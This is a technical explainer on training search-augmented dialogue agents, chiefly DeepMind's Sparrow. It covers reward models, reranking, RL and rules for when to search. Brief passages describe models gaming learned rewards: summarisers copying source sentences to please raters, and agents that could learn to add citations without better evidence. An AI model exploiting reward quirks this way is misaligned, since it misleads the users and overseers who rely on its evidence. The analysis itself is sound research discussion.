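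People wrote all the queries in Wizard of the Internet, and choosing a good one can mean trying several and reading the results of each. In *Search-Engine-augmented Dialogue Response Generation with Cheaply Supervised Query Production*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) replaced this work with an automatic score. They used existing conversations in which people had discussed Wikipedia articles. A query was probably useful at a given point in a conversation if it retrieves an article that shares many distinctive words with what the person said next.

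For each turn, their software collected about 17 candidate queries, all of them phrases from the conversation so far. It ran each one through Wikipedia's search engine and compared the articles with the person's next reply. With u as that reply and k₁, k₂, … as the articles that query q retrieves, the score is

s(q) = max(BM25(k₁, u), BM25(k₂, u), …).

BM25 is a standard measure of word overlap that gives rarer words more weight. Before computing the score, the software added the names that pronouns in the reply referred to and removed common function words. The model first learned to choose the highest-scoring candidate, then was trained further by reinforcement learning with the score as its reward. The human reply is available only during training, so in use the model has to choose a candidate based only on the conversation.

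In one test conversation, two people talked about the Canadian band Nickelback, and then one of them named Rush as their favourite. The trained model searched for "Rush" and supplied the band's founding date. A simpler method, which picked phrases by how distinctive their words were, searched for "Nickelback", and the resulting reply credited Rush with Nickelback's 50 million album sales.

In 62.4% of cases, the best version's first result was the article the person had used, compared with 43.4% for the simpler method. A system trained on human labels of the right article reached 67.6%, on a measure that Wang and colleagues consider roughly comparable. Automatic scoring therefore came close to human labelling and cost much less, although accuracy fell to around 45% late in a conversation.

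The approach takes little work only if suitable conversations already exist. The overlap is informative because the people in these conversations had read articles before replying. The best version could search only for phrases already in the conversation, so it could not have corrected "Raleigh" to "Rayleigh" unless the right spelling had also appeared there. Wang and colleagues found that 4.7% of turns needed no outside knowledge, but their model wrote a query for those as well.

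### What each method labels

The methods differ most in which parts of a searching turn they give the model to learn from.

| Source of training data | Decision to search | Query | Passage | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komeili and colleagues | Recorded but not used | Written by wizards | Sentences clicked by wizards | Written by wizards |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | Workers judge whether a draft needs research | Written by workers | Web pages cited by workers | Drafts rewritten by workers |
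| Nakano and colleagues | None | Written by demonstrators | Quoted by demonstrators | Written by demonstrators |
| Xu and colleagues | None | Corrected by users | Selected by users | Corrected by users |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Scored automatically | None | From existing conversations |

Replies and queries are comparatively easy to record because people produce them during the task. A decision not to search is not recorded unless the developers ask about it, as Thoppilan and colleagues did. An unnecessary search is also the hardest error to correct afterwards, because a user who receives a good reply has little reason to complain about it.

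### Models as demonstrators

By 2026, developers of search agents were mostly replacing human demonstrators with language models. According to *SAGE* (2026), the cost of collecting good examples of complete searches led researchers in 2025 to reward correct final answers instead. Others still begin with supervised fine-tuning, using examples written by a strong "teacher" model. Each example records a complete search, including the reasoning, queries, results and answer.

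*IterSynth* (2026) describes how a Qwen model with 397 billion weights wrote the training examples for one with 8 billion. Software repaired invalid tool calls, removed invented reasoning steps and kept only searches that ended in a correct answer, which left about 10,000. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 as teachers. When several attempts at a short-answer question succeeded, the researchers kept only the shortest, so the student learned from efficient searches. A human demonstrator would rarely answer the same question several times to find the shortest search.

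An automated pipeline can produce many example searches even when most attempts fail. The one in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) turned 50,000 paths through a database of facts into 24,000 questions, which yielded about 7,000 valid searches averaging 12 tool calls each. The chip company NVIDIA used them in fine-tuning its model Nemotron 3 Super. At WebGPT's pace of 15 minutes per search, people would have needed about 1,750 hours to write as many, and their searches would probably have been shorter.

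Developers can also give the teacher cleaner text than the student will have. In *OpenSeeker* (2026), the teacher works from summaries of earlier search results, which helps it choose good next steps. The student then trains on the same steps with the original, cluttered pages in its context. This avoids the problem Komeili and colleagues had with the wizards' pages, because the student learns from the kind of text it will see in use.

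The wizards' data include few cases where a model should answer directly, and model-written demonstrations have not filled this gap. Developers who keep only the searches that lead to a correct answer need questions whose answers software can check, and much of conversation has no such questions. They also tend to choose questions that require a search. The recipe in *Iris* (2026) discards every question that a reference model can answer from memory, and *LongSeeker* (2026) uses only questions that take several steps to answer. The resulting data include even fewer cases where a model should answer directly than the wizards' conversations do.

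Some training formats include the choice of whether to search at each step of a question. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) prompts the model to divide each question into steps and search only in those that need evidence. In the other steps, the model draws a conclusion from what it already knows or has just read. The model can therefore practise answering part of a question without searching, although the task is still to answer factual questions rather than hold a conversation.

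## Learning from ratings of answers with and without evidence

Comparisons between replies can teach a model when not to search, which demonstrations rarely do. DeepMind researchers had the agent reply to the same message with and without a search, then asked raters which reply was best. Raters could choose without knowing how to write a good query or how reliable the model's knowledge of the subject was without a search.

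### Four replies to the same message

In the main rating task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and four possible replies. Glaese and colleagues generated two of the replies with the prompt without search roles. For each of the other two, the model first wrote a search query and received a passage from Google's results. The rater saw each passage beside its reply. The rater then picked the best of the four replies, and the conversation continued from there. A model also wrote candidates for the user's messages, and raters chose among them in the same way.

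Suppose a user in Britain asks when the clocks go back this autumn. Of the two replies without evidence, one gives the right date and the other is wrong by a week. Of the two with evidence, one comes from the query "when do clocks go back 2022" and shows a page with the date, while the other comes from the query "autumn clocks" and describes a shop's wall clocks. If the rater picks the reply that shows the page with the date, the choice counts in favour of its wording, its query and the decision to search. If the user had only written "Thanks, that's all", the rater would probably have picked a reply without evidence, and that choice would count against searching after such a message.

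A single choice doesn't show which of these influences mattered. For example, the rater may have picked the reply with the date because it was shorter. Over thousands of conversations, such accidents largely cancel out, and raters should prefer grounded replies mostly where evidence is useful.

Raters answered some other questions before choosing a favourite, each with "yes", "no" or "not sure":

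- Before seeing any replies, they judged whether the agent should search the internet to support its response.
- For each reply with evidence, they judged whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.
- For each reply without evidence, they judged whether it was plausible and whether facts quoted from the internet could support it.

Raters could also mark all the replies as good or all as poor. Sparrow's training relied on the raters' choices between replies, and the researchers used the answers about whether to search to evaluate it.

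The raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They began with five to ten practice tasks, each followed by the researchers' answer and an explanation. Glaese and colleagues kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the check questions mixed in with the real tasks.

### The comparisons

The preference data came from several rounds of collection, with different numbers of replies to choose from.

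| Type of comparison | Number |
|---|---|
| Two replies, neither with evidence | 6,094 |
| Two replies, evidence optional | 5,083 |
| Three replies, evidence optional | 6,034 |
| Four replies, evidence optional | 32,405 |
| Five replies, evidence optional | 245 |
| Two GopherCite answers, both with evidence | 23,412 |

Of the 73,273 comparisons in total, about 60% could pair a reply that uses evidence with one that doesn't, and only these can teach a model when to include evidence. The GopherCite comparisons, almost a third of the total, show which of two grounded answers raters prefer, but they don't show whether to search.

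Showing raters four replies at once saves time because they read the conversation only once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used four options for this reason when they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on human choices. They had first asked people to score each text with a number, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently.

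### Turning choices into scores

Sparrow's preference reward model is a copy of Chinchilla with a small added layer that outputs the score. Glaese and colleagues retrained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, so the reward models and the agent could share the other 64, which saved memory.

The scores have to predict which reply a rater will pick. For replies with scores r₁ to rₙ, the predicted probability that the rater picks reply b is

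P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₙ)).

This function is called a softmax. With two replies, it gives the same result as the formula for a pair of replies in the first section. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. The loss for one comparison is

−log P(b), where b is the reply the rater picked.

Glaese and colleagues print this term without the minus sign, as do Ziegler and colleagues. This must be a slip in the notation, because taken literally it would train the model to give the lowest scores to the replies people liked best. The sample code in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes the minus sign.

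During training, software splits each comparison into pairs of the chosen reply and one rejected reply, so a choice among four gives three pairs. It then adds to each pair a distractor, a reply taken at random from an unrelated conversation. Replies to the same message are usually all on topic, so without distractors the reward model would train on few examples of fluent replies that are off topic.

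For example, suppose the model scores the chosen reply 1, the rejected reply 0 and the distractor −2. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1 + 0.14), or about 71%, and the loss is 0.35. If the model had instead scored the chosen reply 0 and the rejected reply 1, the probability would be 26% and the loss 1.35.

The complete loss has two more terms:

L = α × L_class + (1 − α) × (−log P(b)) + β × (r₁ + … + rₙ)².

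L_class measures how well the model predicts whether raters judged a grounded reply both supported and plausible. A separate output makes this prediction, but it depends on the same retrained layers as the score, so learning to predict support also shapes the features that the score relies on. Glaese and colleagues found that the extra task improved the model's predictions of raters' choices.

The last term keeps the scores centred on zero, so that zero stands for a reply of roughly average quality. Without it, adding ten to every score would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, and a score would have no fixed meaning. Glaese and colleagues used this zero point when a rater marked every reply as poor. They trained the model as if the rater had picked an imaginary reply with a score of zero, which pushes the scores of the real replies below average. When a rater declared a tie,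 they trained the model to give each reply an equal probability.

### Scoring a search before the reply exists

A candidate with evidence consists of a query, search results and a reply. If the reward model were trained only on complete candidates, it would not have been trained to score a query alone, which it has to do during reinforcement learning. Glaese and colleagues therefore created two further comparisons whenever a candidate had evidence. They cut the candidate off after the query in one and after the search results in the other, and kept the rater's original choice for both.

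In the example about the clocks, the rater preferred the grounded reply with the date to the ungrounded reply that was a week out. This choice yields three comparisons:

1. The query, passage and reply together beat the ungrounded reply.
2. The query and passage beat the ungrounded reply.
3. The query alone beats the ungrounded reply.

The reward model can learn from the last of these that searching is a good move when someone asks for a date. If the rater had preferred the reply without evidence, the model would learn the opposite from the same comparison. When both candidates searched, the shortened versions compare two queries. Here "when do clocks go back 2022" ranks above "autumn clocks", although no rater judged the queries themselves.

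A query's score therefore predicts how much raters will like the reply it leads to. The labels used to learn this prediction are noisy because they also depend on whether Google happens to return the right article and whether the model reads it correctly, so a vague query can be labelled better than a good one.

### Choosing among eight candidates

DeepMind also used the reward model for reranking. For each message from the user, the full version of Sparrow worked as follows:

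1. It wrote four replies without evidence.
2. It wrote two search queries, and software fetched two passages for each.
3. It wrote one reply from each of the four passages.
4. The reward models scored all eight replies, and the user saw the best one.

The score also depends on a second reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow has kept to each of 23 rules, such as not claiming to have a body and not giving medical advice. For this model, raters had tried to lead Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then reported whether it had. The two models' outputs combine as

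R = [e^(R_pr) / (e^(R_pr) + e^(AVG))] × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n).

R_pr is the reply's preference score, and AVG is the average preference score on held-out data. The part in square brackets is the predicted probability that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. R₁ to Rₙ are the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each of the n rules, and the second part of the formula is their geometric mean.

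Suppose a user asks how long hedgehogs hibernate. One candidate answer comes with a passage from a wildlife charity's website, and the other is given from memory. The average preference score is 0.

| | Grounded reply | Ungrounded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of beating an average reply | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean over the rules | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Combined score | 0.72 | 0.58 |

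The user sees the grounded reply. If the user then answers "Lovely, thank you!", Sparrow again produces one grounded and one ungrounded candidate. A passage about hedgehogs adds nothing to a reply to thanks, so the preference scores might be −0.8 for the grounded reply and 0.5 for the ungrounded one. With the same values for the rules, the combined scores are 0.29 and 0.60, and the user sees the ungrounded reply. With this method, Sparrow agreed with raters about whether to show evidence on about 90% of turns. Sparrow had already run both searches before reranking, so leaving out the evidence did not save any work.

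The formula has two weaknesses. It has no separate term for support, so a reply can win without support from its passage if the preference model scores it highly enough. The geometric mean also reduces the effect of breaking a single rule. If a reply has only a 20% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22, the mean is still 0.93. In the hedgehog example, the grounded reply would win easily even with that penalty.

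### Practice conversations

Reranking increases the computation needed for every reply, because the agent has to write eight for each one the user sees. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none to each reply afterwards. Developers can combine the two.

Glaese and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters had preferred and on conversations in which Sparrow had behaved well. Reinforcement learning started from the resulting model. It used self-play, in which one model plays every part in a conversation: the user, the writer of search queries and Sparrow itself. The process repeated these steps:

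1. Software drew an unfinished conversation from a store. At the start, the store held ELI5 questions, parts of conversations with real people, and provocative questions written by a prompted Chinchilla.
2. The model received the prompt for one role and wrote a single statement in that role.
3. The reward models scored the statement, and the algorithm updated the model's weights.
4. If the statement had the right format and a high enough reward, software added it to the conversation and returned the conversation to the store. After a query, it also fetched a passage from Google and added that.

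Conversations could grow to 12 statements. As they grew, Sparrow practised on follow-up questions as well as opening ones.

Each statement was a separate episode, the unit that receives a reward in reinforcement learning. A turn with a search took two episodes, one for the query and one for the reply. The algorithm, advantage actor-critic, compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward in that conversation. It makes a statement more probable if the reward is higher than the estimate, and less probable if it is lower.

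The reward depended on the role. Glaese and colleagues found that training worked better with two preference models, one trained on all the comparisons and the other only on statements without evidence.

| Statement | Preference model trained on all data | Preference model trained without evidence | Rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search query | Yes | No | No |
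| User's message | No | Yes | No |

For a reply of T tokens, the reward was

R = preference score + average rule score − βT − γ × (1 if the format is invalid, otherwise 0).

The preference and rule scores were first rescaled so that neither would dominate because of its units. The length penalty β was small, so it encouraged short replies only slightly, while the formatting penalty γ was large enough to make a badly formatted reply a clear failure.

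A model trained only to raise this reward could end up producing the same high-scoring statement again and again. To prevent this, the training penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues had used a similar penalty. In their version, a reply y to the text x receives

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, ρ is the original model's probability for the reply and π is the trained model's. If training has made a reply ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty also keeps the agent close to the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge.

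Collecting new ratings during training also helps with this problem. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, they kept collecting ratings of its newest summaries and retraining the reward model. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries 71% of the time over those of a model trained only on ratings of the original model's text. DeepMind likewise collected new comparisons as Sparrow improved and added them to the training data.

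### What reinforcement learning left out

The appendix of the Sparrow paper says that during reinforcement learning, software decided at random whether Sparrow would search, with equal chances either way. Sparrow therefore practised both answering factual questions from memory and replying to small talk with a web page in its context. It became better at both kinds of reply, but the training was limited in what it could teach about searching because no reward depended on choosing between them. The reinforcement-trained versions instead relied on reranking to decide whether to use evidence. The simplest of them wrote one reply with evidence and one without, and showed the one with the higher score.

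The second is that a query's reward came only from the reward model's score for that query. Glaese and colleagues call this reward "myopic" and note that they could have added the reward for the reply that followed. Sparrow's query for the campsite in Cornwall, which led to an inn in Jersey, illustrates the problem. A query that names the inn and asks about a bar looks sensible, so a reward model given only the query has no basis for a low score. Adding the reward for the reply would have helped where a poor query led to a visibly poor reply, but not in this case, because the reply matched the page.

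The reward model contains some information about replies because it learned to score queries from choices between finished candidate replies, but that information is averaged over past conversations. If a particular query fails, the model that wrote it gets no training signal from that failure.

### How often the evidence supported the reply

To measure the effect of each method, raters judged replies in conversations that began with 200 test messages. Half were ELI5 questions, and half came from people asked to put factual questions to Sparrow. The table covers turns where raters thought the agent needed evidence. The first column of figures gives the share of replies with evidence that were both supported and plausible, and the second gives the share of turns where the agent showed evidence. The last column multiplies the two, so it counts a turn without evidence as a failure.

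| Version | Supported and plausible (90% interval) | Evidence shown | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, chooses whether to search | 57% (52–62%) | 84% | 48% |
| Prompted, always searches | 61% (59–63%) | 100% | 61% |
| Reinforcement-trained, two candidates | 68% (64–72%) | 87% | 59% |
| Prompted, chooses whether to search | 70% (64–76%) | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted, eight candidates | 71% (67–75%) | 88% | 62% |
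| Fine-tuned, eight candidates | 76% (72–80%) | 91% | 69% |
| Reinforcement-trained, eight candidates | 78% (73–83%) | 84% | 66% |

The intervals here are wider than the published ones. Glaese and colleagues describe their margins as 90% intervals, but each margin equals one standard error, and the margin of a 90% interval is about 1.6 standard errors.

The rate rose by 17 percentage points from the prompted model that always searched to the full version of Sparrow. Reranking accounts for about 10 of those points, since it raised the prompted model's rate from 61% to 71% without changing the weights of the model writing the replies. Going from two to eight candidates raised the reinforcement-trained model's rate by the same amount, from 68% to 78%. Supervised fine-tuning added about 5 points to the prompted model with eight candidates, and reinforcement learning added another 2.

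The last two versions differ by 2 points, less than the standard error of that difference (about 3.6 points), so these ratings don't show that reinforcement learning made replies better supported. Fine-tuning alone also made little difference. Without reranking, the fine-tuned model scored 57%, no better than the prompted model that always searched.

The gain from reranking also looks smaller when turns without evidence are counted. The prompted model gave a supported and plausible grounded reply on 61% of turns when it always searched, and on 62% with reranking of eight candidates. Reranking cut the share of turns with a poor grounded reply from 39% to about 26%, but nearly all of the replies that replaced them had no evidence. The reward model was better at discarding weak evidence than the prompted model was at finding stronger evidence. The effect is more extreme when the prompted model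 decided for itself whether to search. Its replies with evidence were supported and plausible 70% of the time, almost as often as with eight candidates, but it showed evidence on only 70% of the turns that needed it.

The product is a harsh measure because an ungrounded reply can be the right one. For example, Sparrow was supposed to decline some medical questions regardless of what a search found. The fine-tuned model with eight candidates scores slightly higher on this measure than the reinforcement-trained one, but the difference is again small enough to be due to chance.

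### How far raters agreed

Raters often disagreed about which reply was best. Glaese and colleagues left out ties and found that raters agreed 67% of the time in evaluations with three replies, compared with about 33% for random picks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44, which Glaese and colleagues call fairly low.

Agreement on the four-reply comparisons used for training may have been lower still. The three-reply evaluations compared different versions of the agent, including one that always searched and one that never did, so their replies probably differed more than four replies from similar models would. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, even though they had designed the task. They agreed with their hired raters 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on whether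 a text was positive in tone.

A reward model can still learn from such data if the disagreements are random. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of picking the better of two replies. A single choice is weak evidence, but the better kind of reply will win about 700 of 1,000 similar comparisons. Such disagreement mainly means developers need more comparisons and have trouble detecting small differences between versions of an agent.

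Biases that raters share do more harm than random errors, because the reward model only learns them more reliably from more ratings. The summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Sparrow's raters may have encouraged copying in the same way, since a reply that repeats its evidence is easy to mark as supported.

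### Citations and raters' preferences

Current assistants often cite many pages in one answer, which makes it harder to judge whether the pages support the claims. *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from two models that could search the web. The number of citations influenced their votes even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. A reward model trained on votes like these could teach an agent to add links without improving its evidence.

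More careful raters may not share this bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. The researchers could open the cited sources. The paper estimated the effect of each feature while holding others constant, including the answer's length and how much of its content the other answer lacked. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the variety of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. A set of 169 choices by people who had doctorates or were studying for them showed effects in the same direction. These raters also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

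The two results don't necessarily conflict. The votes in *Search Arena* came from a public website and covered all kinds of requests, while the researchers judged answers in scientific fields. The effects that Hou and colleagues found are also small compared with the disagreement between raters, although reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference by rewarding it in every reply.

Sparrow's raters had an easier task because each grounded reply came with a single passage of about 80 words. They had to say whether the passage supported the reply before they picked a favourite. Checking a reply against ten linked pages could take most of an hour.

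Developers now often replace raters with language models, whose choices can differ from people's. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open-weight models, without access to the cited pages. All four favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. One of the four, Skywork, was trained specifically as a reward model. When an answer's lead in citations over the other answer grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen by Skywork fell by 12.8 points. An agent trained on Skywork's choices would probably learn to cite less than one trained on the researchers' choices, whether or not its claims needed a source.

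## Choosing between searching and answering directly

Sparrow's raters compared finished replies, so they could see what each search had found before judging whether it helped. To avoid an unnecessary search, an agent must decide before it searches, using only the conversation and its parametric knowledge.

### When a search is worth its cost

An agent should search when the expected improvement in its reply exceeds the cost of searching. The cost includes time and money, and also the risk that a misleading page will spoil a reply that would otherwise have been good. Four quantities describe the choice:

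- p is the chance that a direct reply would be good.
- r is the chance that searching would repair a direct reply that was going to be bad.
- m is the chance that searching would spoil a direct reply that was going to be good.
- c is the cost of a search in time and money, as a fraction of the value of a good reply.

Searching is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × r − p × m > c.

The table applies this to three messages, using invented numbers. A good reply scores 100 points, a bad one scores 0, and a search subtracts 3 points.

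| | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Who won yesterday's by-election?" | "Thanks, that's all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a direct reply is good (p) | 98% | 5% | 97% |
| Chance that searching repairs a bad reply (r) | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| Chance that searching spoils a good reply (m) | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Points gained from repairs | 1.8 | 80.8 | 0 |
| Points lost from spoiled replies | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
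| Cost of the search | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Net gain from searching | −2.2 | 77.7 | −12.7 |

The agent should search only for the by-election. A search for Australia's capital would nearly always find Canberra, but the model can nearly always name it unaided, so the search would rarely improve the answer. If searches took no time or compute, that one would be just worth running. A search after the thank-you message would do harm even then, because no page can improve the reply and the agent may include irrelevant material from one.

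Rearranging the inequality gives a threshold for p. The agent should search if

p < (r − c) / (r + m).

With the figures for Australia's capital, the threshold is 96%. With a poor search engine, where searching repaired only half of the bad replies and spoiled a tenth of the good ones, the threshold would fall to 78%. For a question about the dose of a medicine, a good reply might be worth ten times as much relative to the penalty for searching. That would raise the threshold from 96% to almost 99%, so an agent with a 98% chance of being right should still search.

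Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus its usual price for the text that Claude reads. Search results count as input again on later turns, so a search early in a conversation keeps adding to the bill.

The risk from misleading pages is harder to estimate. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares four sources of pages and reports that live web search gave the most accurate answers but lower accuracy on questions where the model should have abstained.

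An agent cannot observe p, r or m directly, and estimating only one of them well is not enough. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how models learn to seek information, distinguishes between recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve, and estimating whether retrieval is worthwhile. For instance, an agent may be very unsure what a user's friend meant by a short text message, but no web page contains the answer. Here p is low and r is close to zero, so the agent should not search.

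### Fixed rules

The simplest rules are to always search or never search, regardless of the message. An agent that always searches needs no computation to decide, but it runs a search even after a "thank you" and then has to reply with an irrelevant page in its context. An agent that never searches responds quickly and uses little computation, but it gives out-of-date answers about anything that has changed since its training.

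A fixed rule can still suit a product whose users nearly all want the same thing, such as news. In the older Chat Completions interface that OpenAI offers developers, the search model searches the web before every reply, while in the newer Responses interface the model decides whether to search.

An agent that chooses well when to search should do better than one that always searches or one that never does, so Glaese and colleagues included a prompted model of each of these two kinds in their three-reply evaluations. They avoided two-reply comparisons because raters might have relied on a general preference for or against evidence instead of reading carefully.

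### Comparing the next labels

The version of Sparrow that chose for itself compared the probabilities of the two labels that could come next in its script. It searched if

log P("Search Query" | c) > log P("Sparrow" | c),

where c is the conversation. After a question about yesterday's by-election, the two probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.2. After "Thanks, that's all", they might be 0.1 and 0.8. The comparison takes little computation and needs no second model, and the agent pays for a search only when it chooses one.

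The weakness is that these probabilities describe what usually comes next in a script of this kind. In Sparrow's prompt, seven of the nine user messages lead to a search. Adding several examples of small talk would probably make the agent search less, although the knowledge stored in its parameters would be the same. The rule also ignores the time and computation a search takes. A developer could correct for this by requiring the label for a query to be more probable than the label for a reply by some margin.

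Supervised fine-tuning raised this version's evidence rate from 70% (of roughly 250 turns) to 84% (of roughly 340), a difference too large to be due to chance. Fine-tuning did not improve the grounded replies themselves, so the model had evidently learned when to search without learning to use the results better.

### A separate classifier

A developer can also train a classifier to decide whether to search. The classifier scores the user's message, perhaps together with the earlier conversation, and the agent searches if the score is above a threshold. The classifier can be much smaller than the model that writes the replies. Meta's BlenderBot 2 also used a smaller model alongside its dialogue model, though to write search queries. Xu and colleagues report that the query generator had 400 million weights and the dialogue model 2.7 billion.

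*Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) describes a service Google sold in 2024 that decided whether to search for each prompt, since not every message needs a search and each search adds cost and delay. The service gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1, higher for prompts more likely to benefit from search results. It searched if the score reached a threshold, which was 0.3 unless the developer changed it.

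Below the threshold, the model could still answer, but without search results. A grounded query cost 3.5 cents at the time. If the score had been an accurate probability that searching would help, a threshold of 0.3 would have suited a developer who valued a helpful search at about 12 cents (3.5 ÷ 0.3). Google did not describe the score as a probability, so developers had to find thresholds by experiment. Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search* advised them to collect a representative set of queries, sort them by score and see where searching stopped being useful.

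A classifier that receives only the prompt must estimate whether the main model can answer it. If the developer replaces that model with one trained on more recent text, the classifier will keep triggering searches that are no longer necessary. A classifier that receives only the latest message will also be unreliable on questions like "What do they do up there?", whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

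Some classifiers estimate how complex a question is. *MetaRAG* (2026), a paper on training agents that search, mentions earlier methods, including Adaptive-RAG (2024), that route questions to different retrieval systems by complexity. Complexity can help predict how many searches a question needs, but it is a poor guide to whether the question needs a search at all. "Who is the prime minister?" is simple but calls for a search, while a hard algebra problem may not need one.

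Google has since moved away from separate scores. According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite did not support the threshold, and current Gemini models decide for themselves whether to search.

### The model's own uncertainty

The agent can also use the main model's probabilities to estimate p. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called confidence-based gating, in which the agent searches when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. One way to measure confidence is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

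H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …),

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of those tokens. Suppose the model has written "She was born in" and has to continue with a year. If it gives one year a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it divides the probability equally among ten years, the entropy is 3.3 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the agent would search only in the second case. FLARE, a method from 2023, belongs to this family.

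Self-RAG, also from 2023, trains a single model to write the answer, request retrieval and criticise its own output, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*. The model uses special tokens for the requests and criticism. When its draft is uncertain, it produces the token that requests retrieval, and the retrieved passages go into the next step. The survey reports that this made answers more factual than a fixed retrieval routine did, while avoiding unnecessary searches.

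One weakness of uncertainty measures based on token probabilities is that they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A reply to "How are you?" could begin in dozens of good ways, so the entropy of the first token may be high even when there is nothing to look up.

A model can also be confident in outdated information. If its training text named the same person as prime minister thousands of times, it will still give that name a high probability after the person has left office. Uncertainty is least useful for deciding when to search in such cases, which are among the main reasons for having a search tool.

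Searching can't resolve every kind of uncertainty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, lists several causes of uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). A search can help if the model's information is missing or out of date. If the request is ambiguous, the agent may have to ask what the user means. Some questions have no definite answer, such as what would have happened if a past event had gone differently.

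A good estimate of uncertainty helps only if the agent acts on it. At each step of a search, *MetaRAG* tests whether the model judges that it can answer from the question and the results so far, then compares this judgement with what the model does next. The training signal comes from mismatches, where the model searches again after judging the material sufficient (too much searching) or answers after judging it insufficient (too little). *AdaSearch* (2025) makes the judgement an explicit step, trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons about whether its parametric knowledge is enough before it either answers or searches. A user can read that reasoning to see why the agent searched.

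### Writing both replies and choosing afterwards

The full version of Sparrow generated candidate replies both with and without search results, then chose one by reranking them. Its choice could therefore take into account the pages that the search found, which none of the earlier methods can do.

This makes the decision easier, because the agent no longer has to predict r and m. If the search returns a useless page, the reward model can give the reply based on it a low score. Glaese and colleagues compare this to a "reject option", which lets a system decline to use a prediction that isn't good enough.

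Reranking saves no searches, because the agent runs them before choosing which reply to show. At Anthropic's current price, Sparrow's two searches per message would cost $20 per 1,000 messages, not counting the extra replies. Once the agent has searched, the cost c should no longer affect its choice, so it should show a grounded reply that is only slightly better, even if the search was not worth running.

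The prompted and fine-tuned models both showed evidence more often when reranking than when comparing labels. With eight candidates, the reinforcement-trained model had an evidence rate of 84%, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's replies without evidence, so that they ranked first more often.

The choice between searching and answering directly is only as good as the reward model, which can score a wrong answer supported by a convincing page above a correct reply from memory.

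Developers can use such comparisons to train a method that needs less computation. They can have the agent write both kinds of reply for a sample of conversations, record how much better the grounded reply was, and train a classifier to predict that difference from the conversation alone. The agent then has to write both replies only during data collection. *From Search to Decision* calls such measured gains useful supervision for search decisions and names two systems, CoBRA and s3, that use gains of this kind.

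### How often Sparrow agreed with raters

Glaese and colleagues compared the full version of Sparrow's decisions about searching with raters' judgements on 631 turns. The raters had made their judgements before seeing any reply. Most of the test messages were requests for information, so the researchers added 100 conversational questions, which Chinchilla had generated when prompted for a list of questions to ask someone.

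Sparrow's decision about whether to show evidence matched the rater's judgement on over 90% of turns. Glaese and colleagues consider this a particularly strong result because the training used only raters' choices between replies.

On 7% of turns, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed none. The 84% evidence rate implies that Sparrow left out evidence 16% of the time, but that is a share of only the turns that needed evidence. Sparrow gave 220 replies with evidence on those turns, so at a rate of 84% there must have been about 262 of them, including about 42 where it gave no evidence. If these turns are among the 631, as seems likely, then 42 ÷ 631 gives the published 7%.

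On the same assumption, raters thought evidence unnecessary on about 370 turns, so an agent that never showed evidence would have agreed with them 58% of the time. Sparrow agreed with them much more often, and it showed unwanted evidence on less than 3% of all turns. It more often left out evidence that raters expected, on about one in six of the turns that needed it.

Raters changed their minds about 51% of these omissions. After reading Sparrow's reply, they agreed that evidence would not be useful. Glaese and colleagues found three common explanations for the rest:

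- The question would normally need evidence, but Sparrow correctly declined to answer it, for example because it asked for medical advice.
- All the search results were poor, so reranking chose a reply without evidence.
- The rater had made a simple labelling mistake.

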